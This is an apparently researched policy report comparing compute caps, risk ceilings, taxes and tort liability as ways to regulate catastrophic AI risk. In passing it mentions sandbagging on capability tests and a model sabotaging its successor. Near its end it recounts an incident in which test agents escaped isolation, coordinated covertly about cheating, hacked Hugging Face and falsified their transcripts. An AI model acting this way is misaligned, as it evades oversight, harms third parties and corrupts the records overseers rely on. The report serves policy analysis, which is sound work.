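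The company then converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and sorts the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgement. Work that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capability work. The definition has fuzzy edges, as Larsen and Dean admit, but they think this tolerable so long as no large gain in capability can come from compute on the permitted side. In their example of a company under no limits, the result looks like this:

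| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with outputs used for training | 2% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company would publish such a table perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 projects drawn at random, weighted by compute, from those it classed as non-capability work. If a tenth of the compute in that category were really capability research, 30 draws would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, they would include one only 45% of the time, although a year of fortnightly reports would almost certainly include one. A misleading description could still hide a capability project that was drawn, so a third-party auditor also has to verify the disclosure. Larsen and Dean want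 the figures to appear eventually in financial reports or some other place where a false statement brings real liability.

They don't think the basic version would work against companies trying to evade it. A company could use computers that don't appear in its log, or describe capability research as something else. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even then. Whether that is good enough depends on the cap. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, a developer with a limit of 20% could really be using 26%, which is tolerable, but one with a limit of 5% could be using 11%, more than twice the legal limit.

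### Four ways to pace the frontier

A limit of 5% is plausible. In August 2026, after about a week's work, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published four options, one of which would leave 5%. They would start with the simplest option and move towards better ones that are harder to run.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including unreleased ones. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

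Lifland and colleagues would set minimum shares, perhaps 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety work that the company must publish, including the code. Because the work is published, the auditor doesn't have to decide what counts as safety. A company could still use that 25% for capability research, but it would bear the whole cost and its rivals would share the results. They assume that some capability gains will leak out of the safety work anyway, worth about as much as another 5% of compute. They would start with a safety share of only 5%, partly because a company that has to publish everything may keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

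The alternative to minimum shares is the nine-month age limit on models used in AI research. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest one, and it would be 21 points behind if the pace of progress doubled. An age limit therefore tightens automatically when AI progress speeds up, whereas a FLOP cap loosens. The age limit should also be easier to accept for people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development, because if they are right, it would barely slow research. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and Lifland and colleagues think they could learn to do this.

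IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version of the same idea. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and at what level. A company that crossed that level would have an incentive to move resources into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing models.

All these rules require someone to measure capability, if only to check whether the rules are working. Lifland and colleagues suggest an index like Epoch's, with private tests and more weight on risky abilities. But capability scores would be an unreliable basis for a cap. The uncertainty in Epoch's June record alone equals half a year of progress at the old rate. A developer can also train a model to do badly on the test, although Lifland and colleagues think auditors could usually catch this. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities may appear during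 training, when they are hardest to assess, and that a rule triggered by such abilities would reward developers for not looking for them. These are good reasons to limit research compute and use capability scores to revise that limit, rather than cap the scores themselves.

### A ceiling on risk

Lifland and colleagues prefer a ceiling on estimated risk. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require it to stay below, say, 1% a month.

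Their main reason is that a fixed share of compute slows AI at the wrong time. Most of the delay comes while models are fairly weak, but an extra month is more useful later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. A risk ceiling also rewards safety measures other than slowing down. A company could meet it by withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its successor, or by using an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer. If the company had strong evidence of safety, it could go faster.

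The 1% comes from an illustration by Lifland and colleagues. They suppose that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes the top experts at almost everything would take a year and a half at full speed, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this chance to about 40%. If three companies each run a 1% risk per month for eighteen months, the total risk is 42%. Lifland and colleagues call their ceiling enormously high. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

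They have serious doubts about a risk ceiling. It needs competent assessors and a government that listens to them. Companies will press the assessors for lower risk estimates, and a hostile government could press for higher ones to punish a firm it dislikes. That is harder to do with a compute share that applies to everybody. The estimates would also tend to miss harm that happens later or through others, such as a rival stealing the model, and would give companies little reason to fund long-run safety research. If done badly, a risk ceiling might displace rules that are harder to game.

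If E is the probability of a given catastrophe, each additional hundredth of a percentage point does the same expected harm as the last, at least while the probabilities are small, so d is zero. λ is also zero, because a breakthrough that makes a training run more dangerous raises the amount of risk the company has to account for, not the harm per unit of risk. By Weitzman's rule, a tax on risk would then be better than a cap on risk. The steep damage and positive λ that favour a cap on compute arise because compute is an imperfect measure of danger, so much of the case for a cap would disappear if regulators had a perfect measure.

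Nobody has a measure like that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims in words rather than numbers. It describes expected harm from known misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) as "low", and severe misalignment that pervades a model without anyone knowing as "very unlikely". A regulator with a 1% ceiling would need to know whether "low" means 0.1% or 2%.

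In October, outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

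That last doubt is the most damaging for a risk ceiling. If the estimate doesn't rise when the risk does, a company can stay under the ceiling whatever it builds, and a tax on the estimate would fail in the same way. An assurance that depends on weak models also provides very little evidence about the next, stronger model.

An earlier review had a similar outcome. METR (2026) agreed that the models covered by Anthropic's February report carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. Estimates also change after the fact. According to a security blog's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month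 gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. A tax based on the old rating would have been too low while the gap went unnoticed.

Better access should help. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic opened its internal systems to METR's researchers in October, which is what a risk ceiling would require. But in the high-access assessment that METR published in November, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Two honest assessors with the same files could easily arrive at estimates of 0.5% and 2% a month, only the first of which is under the ceiling.

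## Can a tax be set to match the risk?

A tax can be set to match the risk only very roughly. The right rate depends on how much harm a training run can be expected to do, and estimates of that could differ by a factor of 10,000. A tax has advantages over a limit, but most of the AI taxes that politicians and researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026 were unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### What a tax does well

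A tax applies to every unit of the activity, so under a tax of 8 per unit, a developer saves 8 for each unit it cuts. The EU's compute threshold imposes no extra requirements on a developer just below it, and a cap gives a developer already under its limit no reason to cut further unless it can sell its spare permits.

A tax also lets each developer decide how to cut back. One company may train a smaller model and another may drop some experiments, and the regulator doesn't need to know which is cheaper. Faivre and Cen caution that switching to something untaxed helps only if the substitute does less harm.

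A tax should be fairly easy to collect. Christoph notes that cloud companies already log and bill computing by the chip-hour. Tax authorities already know how to audit companies. In the United States, a tax bill can also pass with a simple majority of the Senate, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. These advantages may matter more in practice than Weitzman's formula.

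The tax revenue could pay for supervision. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress gave the federal standards agency NIST at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 budget year, including up to $10 million for its centre for AI standards. A tax that raised $1 billion a year would bring in about 18 times that $55 million.

### A rate for one training run

Suppose a training run adds 0.01% to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is

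0.0001 × $100 trillion = $10 billion,

and a Pigouvian tax would charge the developer that much, less whatever part of the loss would fall on its owners. If the true probability is ten times lower, the charge should be $1 billion, and if it is ten times higher, $100 billion. The size of the loss is uncertain too. If that estimate could also be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the range widens to between $100 million and $1 trillion.

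Suppose the right charge is $10 billion. If the government charges $1 billion, developers will go ahead with runs that are worth between $1 billion and $10 billion to them, each at an average net loss to the world of up to $9 billion. If it charges $100 billion, developers will give up runs worth between $10 billion and $100 billion, at a loss of up to $90 billion each. Charging too much can therefore lead to larger losses than charging too little, if runs that valuable exist. But developers can carry out postponed runs once the government corrects the rate, while nobody can reverse a catastrophe, which seems a good reason to start with a high charge and lower it later.

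A cap doesn't avoid any of this, because a regulator needs the same estimate to decide how many runs to allow.

The government then has to turn the total into a rate. If the run takes 10²⁶ operations, $10 billion comes to $100 per 10¹⁸ operations. That rate would have to keep rising as algorithms improve.

Charging every company the same rate causes another problem, which a commenter raised on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI progress by taxing training data. As with published models, the first company to reach a new level of capability adds most of the risk, and later ones add less. Suppose the first run adds 0.01% to the chance of disaster and each of four later runs adds 0.001%. The right charges are $10 billion for the leader and $1 billion for each follower. A uniform charge that raised the same total would be $2.8 billion per run, so the leader would pay just over a quarter of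 what it should and the followers nearly three times what they should.

### What the proposed taxes are for

Hardly any of the taxes under discussion are designed to charge for catastrophic risk. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would take a one-time payment in shares from large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* describes a narrower bill from Representative Greg Casar that would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts. According to Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Senator Ron Wyden's data-centre tax is for the communities and workers that construction affects. Virginia has already approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use.

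Academic proposals have similar aims. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend taxing tokens at the point of sale and distinguish the economic risks this would address from the risks from AI's capabilities. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would tax tokens that consumers buy but exempt sales to businesses. O'Neil (2025), in *Taxing AI to serve public good*, prefers to tax energy, chips or computing time. Ramzanali's 34 options include a tax on AI companies' revenue, which would reach developers that make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. None of the 34 is a tax specifically on training runs.

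| Tax | What it charges for | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Use of AI models | Revenue, help for workers |
| Casar's bill | Certain uses of AI | Help for workers |
| Sanders's bill | Owning a large AI company | Sharing the gains |
| Wyden's data-centre tax | Data centres | Help for communities and workers |
| Revenue tax | AI companies' sales | Revenue |
| General compute tax | Chips or computing time | Revenue, slower automation |
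| Data tax | Training data | Slower progress towards dangerous AI |
| Training-run tax | Large training runs | Less catastrophic risk |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested the last of these as better than a tax on each request to a language model. So both taxes in the table that address catastrophic risk come from online essays, while the bills in Congress address something else.

A tax can reduce a risk that its sponsors never considered, but a token tax is poorly suited to doing so. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that one frontier lab's accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. A tax on sales would not apply to any of that spending. It might even speed up research for a while, because a company that sold fewer tokens could give the spare chips to its researchers, although lower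 income would leave it less to spend on chips later. Mowshowitz adds that a charge per request encourages developers to build the most powerful model they can, since a stronger model gets more out of each request.

Gordon and Patel point out that a true windfall tax, levied on unusually high profits, leaves the decision to invest unchanged. It is therefore a good way to raise money but would not discourage a dangerous training run.

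The revenue could still reduce risk if the government spent it well. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* lists AI safety research among the possible uses. The rate of a tax meant to fund that research should depend on the cost of the research, not on the harm a training run does.

### Lost output

Critics of compute taxes mostly argue that they would make the country poorer. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) cites official projections that American productivity will grow by only 1.4% a year until 2035, compared with over 3% in many years of the 1960s. It argues that AI could help close that gap, and that a tax would make AI more expensive for all its users, including drug developers and weather forecasters. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* also warns that a tax would slow innovation. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel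 during the industrial revolution".

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues against the tax using a well-known result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. The result holds that a government should tax what people consume, but not the goods businesses use to make other goods. Compute is used to make many products, so taxing it distorts how all of them are made.

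This is a strong argument against using a compute tax to raise money, but a much weaker one against a tax on catastrophic risk, because the Diamond–Mirrlees result doesn't cover inputs that harm people outside the market. In the model, developers lose 16 in value under the tax of 8, which prevents 40 in damage. The critics are answering people who worry about jobs and revenue, so they count the lost value but have no reason to count the prevented damage.

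Albrecht suggests that the external effects may be positive, because companies learn from each other's training runs and cheaper AI leads to inventions that AI developers aren't paid for. Such benefits would lower the best tax. If each unit of activity brings outsiders a benefit of 3, then with d = 1 the best amount rises from 6 to 7 and the best tax falls from 8 to 6. The benefit would have to be 12 per unit for the best tax to be zero. Albrecht distrusts arguments of this kind, since people can claim whatever external effects they like. That complaint is fair when applied to the harm, since estimates of it range from $100 million to $1 trillion.

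ITIF also expects a tax to push data centres abroad, to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. For catastrophic risk, this is a more serious problem than lost business, because a disaster that starts abroad could harm the country just as much. A cap set by only one country has the same weakness.

Gordon and Patel make a better objection, which is that raising money and slowing AI pull in opposite directions. In the model, a tax of t leaves developers doing 10 − t/2 units, so revenue is

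t × (10 − t/2).

Revenue is highest at a tax of 10, where it comes to 50. If AI turned out to be so dangerous that the right tax was 16, revenue would fall to 32. A finance ministry that had come to rely on the money would have a reason to keep the tax too low.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

So far, only the regulator's estimate of the harm has mattered. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what happens when developers expect less harm than the regulator does.

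In their model, one developer has a new AI system and can release it to everybody, to a limited group as a test, or to nobody. Each user gains u, which the developer collects in the price, but also does harm m to each of the N people in the population. The developer suffers a part of this itself, χm, where χ (chi) is 0 or 1. Leaving aside any harm that users do to themselves, releasing the system is good for society if

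u ≥ (N + χ) × expected m,

but an unregulated developer releases it whenever u ≥ χ × expected m. Nobody knows m at the start. A test in the first period may reveal more about it, and the larger the test, the likelier this is. Everybody then decides again in the second period.

A charge equal to the harm actually done solves the problem if the developer and regulator hold the same beliefs, but not if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose a full release is worth 10 and will do harm of either 0 or 40. The regulator thinks these are equally likely, so an immediate release loses 10 on average. Testing first and releasing only a harmless system gains 5 on average, less the cost of the test. A developer that sees only a 10% chance of harm expects to pay 4 in damages and releases the system at once.

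A tax collected before release, based on the regulator's own estimate, would stop that, because the developer would face a bill of 20 for a product worth 10. But the developer may still choose the wrong size of test. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable launch, so it values the test too highly and exposes too many people to it. A tax could correct this if the regulator knew what each developer believed, but it doesn't, and it can't rely on asking because developers would pay less tax by claiming to be pessimists. The best single rate suits the average developer and leaves the others with tests that are too large or too small.

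Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. First the regulator either permits full release or limits the developer to a test of a fixed size. Then it looks at the results and either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The regulator can achieve the best outcome this way without knowing what developers believe. Developers are all at least as optimistic as the regulator, so they want a test at least as large as the limit and run one of exactly that size.

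The result rules out only taxes with one rate per user. According to a footnote, a tax with a sudden jump, which confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the approved numbers, works just as well, but such a tax is effectively a limit. The best outcome is also judged by the regulator's beliefs, so if the optimists are right, the rule holds back a harmless product.

For catastrophic risk, the test is the bigger difficulty. The economic model assumes that harm grows with the number of users and that a developer can withdraw the system afterwards. A company can withdraw a chatbot but not published weights, and a small test does not protect against a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory. When release is irreversible, there is no second stage, and the regulator can only approve or reject the release. Still, the approach is realistic for models that stay on the developer's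 computers. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which let the company learn about the risks before a wider launch.

### Could a compute tax make AI less safe?

Developers use compute for safety work and to make models more capable, so a tax on all compute discourages both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) works out which effect is larger.

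Their developers race for a prize. Each buys compute at the same price and splits it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers its chance of causing a disaster that hurts everybody. Performance grows with performance compute to the power β. Safety grows with safety compute to the power α, but falls with performance to the power h (θ in their notation), because a more capable system is harder to make safe. Putting these together,

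safety ∝ (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance compute)^(hβ).

If a tax halves both kinds of compute, safety changes by a factor of 2^(hβ − α). It improves if h is greater than α/β and worsens if h is smaller. The same condition holds when developers also adjust how they split their compute.

Here safety means the odds against causing a disaster. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing one, for a total risk of 19%, and α and β are both 0.5. Halving all compute lowers the total risk to 14% if h is 2, but raises it to 22% if h is 0.5. A compute tax therefore reduces risk if safety gets much harder as models improve, and increases it if a modest amount of safety work is enough to keep up with them.

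Nobody has measured h for the most dangerous systems, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Under the formula, taxing only performance compute could avoid this problem, because developers would have no direct reason to cut safety work, and lower performance makes a system safer whenever h is above zero. The government would then need auditors who can tell safety research from performance research.

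Jensen and colleagues find that a very large tax discount for one developer makes disaster unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can be careful without losing its lead. A small discount can make disaster more likely. Even a discount for the more safety-conscious developer can increase the risk, since its rival may take less care in order to stay in the race.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them. In their model, developers can't enter or leave the race, so the results are little help in predicting the effects of a tax high enough to drive some of them out.

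### If capability rises fast

Mowshowitz mainly objects that a tax won't help against a rapid rise in capability. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a tax would cause a short delay at best unless it made up most of the cost of using AI. AI might also develop far faster than tax collectors work.

The first part is largely right about modest taxes. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they take less than eight months to cancel a tax that doubles the price of an operation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing labs that take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. The model has no tax, but if one doubled the price of research compute and the labs bought half as much, the period would lengthen only to 22.1 months. The delay is short because research speed in the model depends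 on the square root of compute, and the labs' total compute doubles every six months anyway.

Four extra months could still be worthwhile. Gan's illustrative starting point is a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the figures imply that the delay would lower it by up to ten percentage points. A cap that halved research compute would add the same four months, so the short delay is not a weakness of taxes in particular. The best pace for the three labs, if they could all commit to it, would take 69 months, which by Gan's equation means cutting research compute more than 800-fold. A regulator could write that limit into law, but would have to guess what tax would achieve it.

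A tax does worse than a cap at holding activity down when AI suddenly becomes more valuable. In the model, if a breakthrough added 20 to the private value of every unit, activity under the tax of 8 would rise from 6 to 16, and the tax would have to rise to 28 to bring it back to 6.

Gan's results suggest that the value of winning also drives the race. With a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing. The harm that labs do to one another accounts for the rest. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's share is 44%. A tax that charged labs only for the harm they did to one another would leave the prize for winning in place. But these figures cover only the labs. A tax based on the whole world's loss would be far larger, and might outweigh even a very large prize.

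In Gan's model, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway through the period and only three months to finish it, and three-quarters of the danger comes in those last three months. Slow tax collection matters less than Mowshowitz suggests, because a developer that expects a high tax will hold back before it has to pay. But the government has to announce the high rate in advance. If it sets the rate once a year, based on the slow early months, the tax will probably be far too low when the danger is greatest.

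## Can liability do the work of a tax?

Liability can replace a tax for accidents whose damages a developer can afford to pay, but not for a catastrophe. Unlike a tax, liability costs the developer nothing unless there is harm. For the earlier training run, with its 0.01% chance of a $100 trillion disaster, the right tax was $10 billion. Under full liability, the developer would owe nothing 9,999 times out of 10,000 and $100 trillion the other time, which also averages $10 billion.

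The main attraction is that the government doesn't have to estimate the 0.01%. A court only has to measure harm that has already happened, and the developer has a reason to work out the risk beforehand because it will get the bill. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants to put liability at the centre of AI policy because it deals directly with the harm that developers leave out of their decisions. (Tort law is the law of compensation for injuries.)

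In the model, full liability does better than either a tax or a cap. A developer that pays for all the harm it does faces the true marginal damage, 2 + E when d = 1, instead of a fixed charge of 8. It stops at the best amount in both cases, 7.33 when θ is +4 and 4.67 when θ is −4. Liability therefore produces the schedule of charges that Weitzman thought impractical, without anyone having to draw it up. It also works after a breakthrough that makes AI both more profitable and more dangerous, because the expected bill rises with the danger. But the developer has to know the danger and expect to pay in full.

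### Liability or rules in advance?

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that decide between liability and rules set in advance. Catastrophic AI harm scores badly on two of them:

| Factor | Liability works well if | Catastrophic AI harm | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risk better than the government | Developers know more, but often not enough | Liability |
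| Ability to pay | The company can cover the harm | The harm could far exceed everything the company owns | Regulation, strongly |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can find and sue whoever is responsible | Victims may be unable to trace the model, or may all be dead | Regulation |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts have little to do | The cost is small next to the stakes | Liability, slightly |

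The developer's superior knowledge helps only if the developer judges the risk realistically. Under liability, the developer acts on its own estimate, so an overly optimistic developer takes too much risk, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

Developers can more easily escape suits over models they publish for download. If a hacker uses a model on the developer's computers, the developer's logs may show it. A hacker who downloads the model leaves no such record, so the victims may never learn which model was used. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this rewards a developer for choosing the riskier kind of release. Courts could make up for the missed cases with larger awards. If victims win only one case in four, for example, awards of four times the harm would restore the developer's incentive to take care. But larger awards make it even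 less likely that the company can pay.

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both generally helps. Regulators lack information, while companies give too little weight to damages that they may never be sued for or may be unable to pay. For a catastrophe, the inability to pay outweighs the other factors.

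### A developer that can't pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose the developer of the training run is worth $100 billion. If the run caused a $100 trillion disaster, the developer could pay for at most 0.1% of the harm. Its expected payment is $10 million instead of $10 billion, so it will go ahead with any run worth more than $10 million to it. In the model, a developer that bears 0.1% of the damage cuts its activity from 10 to 9.994. Even this small reduction assumes that courts would still be able to collect the money after the disaster. A tax paid in advance avoids the problem, because a company worth $100 billion can pay $10 billion.

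The threat of bankruptcy gives the company some reason to make a disaster less likely, but none to make it smaller. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would do $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. If the developer must pay for damage regardless of fault, it loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.

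A company that already expects to owe damages has even less to lose from another accident. If it is worth $100 billion and expects to owe $90 billion for an earlier accident, the next one can cost it only $10 billion. Ramakrishnan worries that such a company might race ahead in the hope of earning enough to pay what it owes.

### Charging for near misses

Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can pay compensation after a true catastrophe, and proposes collecting the money earlier. He calls for two changes to American law in his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. One is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In the magazine Noema, he compares building the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

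The other change concerns punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation. When a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one, Weil would make the developer pay for the larger risk too. Suppose the training run above might also cause a smaller accident with the same underlying cause. For the developer to face the full $10 billion on average, the punitive damages must equal $10 billion divided by the chance of the smaller accident:

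| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | Could a $100 billion company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $100 billion | Only by giving up everything |
| 1% | $1 trillion | No |

So the scheme works only if small accidents, which serve as warnings, are common. Here they have to be at least a thousand times as likely as the disaster. In a post for the research institute LawAI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that give no warning, and that it can't sensibly charge one company for provoking its rivals into a more reckless race.

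The proposal also gives up much of what made liability attractive. To set the punitive damages, a court has to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that didn't happen, which is the same estimate a tax authority needs. The court would have a real accident to learn from, but a jury is unlikely to do much better than the experts, who disagree widely.

Near misses may also be poor guides to the risk of catastrophe. A developer could prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. For example, if a simple filter would have stopped a chatbot from giving bad medical advice, the developer would owe nothing extra for the risk of losing control of AI. This limit is sensible,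 but a court would have to judge how closely an accident is connected to a disaster that has never occurred.

### Insurance and shared liability

Compulsory insurance would let victims collect more. Weil's framework now includes it, and Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. For a 0.01% risk, a $1 trillion policy would cost about $100 million plus the insurer's expenses. That $100 million is ten times what the uninsured company would expect to pay, but only 1% of the expected harm.

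Insurance turns liability back into something like a tax, because developers pay premiums in advance and the insurer sets the rate. The insurer needs to know less than a tax authority because its loss can't exceed the policy limit, but it still has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If its estimate implies a premium of $100 million but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the right premium is anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. No insurer has a record of AI catastrophes to learn from, as motor insurers do with millions of past accidents.

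An insurer with its own money at stake would have good reason to inspect developers and refuse to cover the riskiest. But a single flaw could affect several of its customers at once, and the insurer might then go bankrupt too.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each American nuclear plant carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the reactor operators contribute to a common fund. The Act caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any loss beyond that.

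Five AI developers that each put up $100 billion could pay $500 billion between them, which is 0.5% of a $100 trillion loss. Pooling the money would give each developer a reason to monitor the others. It would also weaken each developer's own incentive to be careful, since one that caused a $100 billion accident would pay only $20 billion. The pool would work well for compensating people after a moderate disaster, but it would do little to discourage an extreme one.

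### Should a careful developer have to pay?

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A company that can't pay for a disaster then has an additional reason to be careful, because care might save it from bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a company worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among several levels of safety. The table works out what each choice costs, in millions of dollars:

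| Safety measures | Cost of measures | Chance of disaster | Measures plus expected harm | Measures plus company's expected bill under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Comprehensive measures are best for the world, but under strict liability the company does best with basic ones. If courts instead apply negligence and accept advanced measures as reasonable care, the company can escape liability for $50 million, which is less than $60 million, so it upgrades. If courts require comprehensive measures, escaping liability costs $200 million, and the company is better off with basic measures and the risk of a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to give a significant incentive for comprehensive measures too, but with these figures the incentive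 is too small.

Negligence also works more like a safety standard than a price. The court sets the standard after the event, perhaps using existing safety rules as a benchmark. A developer that meets it pays nothing for the harm it still does, so liability gives it no reason to do less of the activity. Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow for AI because courts examine a developer's precautions and not whether it should have built the system at all. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find a company negligent for selling something too dangerous to sell, as they have with drugs.

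Strict liability has its own weakness, because developers pay for harm to outsiders but get no reward for benefits to them. In the earlier example, where each unit brings outsiders a benefit of 3, full liability holds activity at 6 when the best amount is 7. Weil would correct this with subsidies, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could target them precisely enough.

Victims may also find it hard to prove their case. Under negligence, they have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, victims have to show that the test would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the model works. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have relaxed such requirements before, as they did for workers with cancers caused by asbestos. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as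 a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide.

Ramakrishnan is more worried that liability discourages developers from looking for danger. Anyone who sues a company can use its record of known risks as evidence, and the world depends on these companies to discover the risks. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check the companies' safety work before any harm occurs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

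The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a near miss of the kind Weil has in mind. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit software flaws, and some of its tasks were accidentally impossible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a METR report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents got around the barriers between them and used a software store as a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

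The incident supports two doubts about liability. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later, so it lacked the knowledge that liability relies on. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* reports that the models seem to have been loose for about a week before anyone traced the attack to OpenAI.

The direct harm was small. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. Hugging Face might not recover its costs. Ramakrishnan notes that tort law offers no remedy when a model repeatedly enters a database without doing tangible damage, even if the owner has to spend heavily to protect itself. Without a successful claim there would normally be no punitive damages either, so Weil's scheme could fail to apply to one of the clearest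 warnings so far.

OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. These precautions are sensible, but they don't reduce the models' tendency to break into systems. Weil concedes that charging for near misses has this weakness.

A court would also have to be careful with the evidence. The agents learned to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators also worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

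California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

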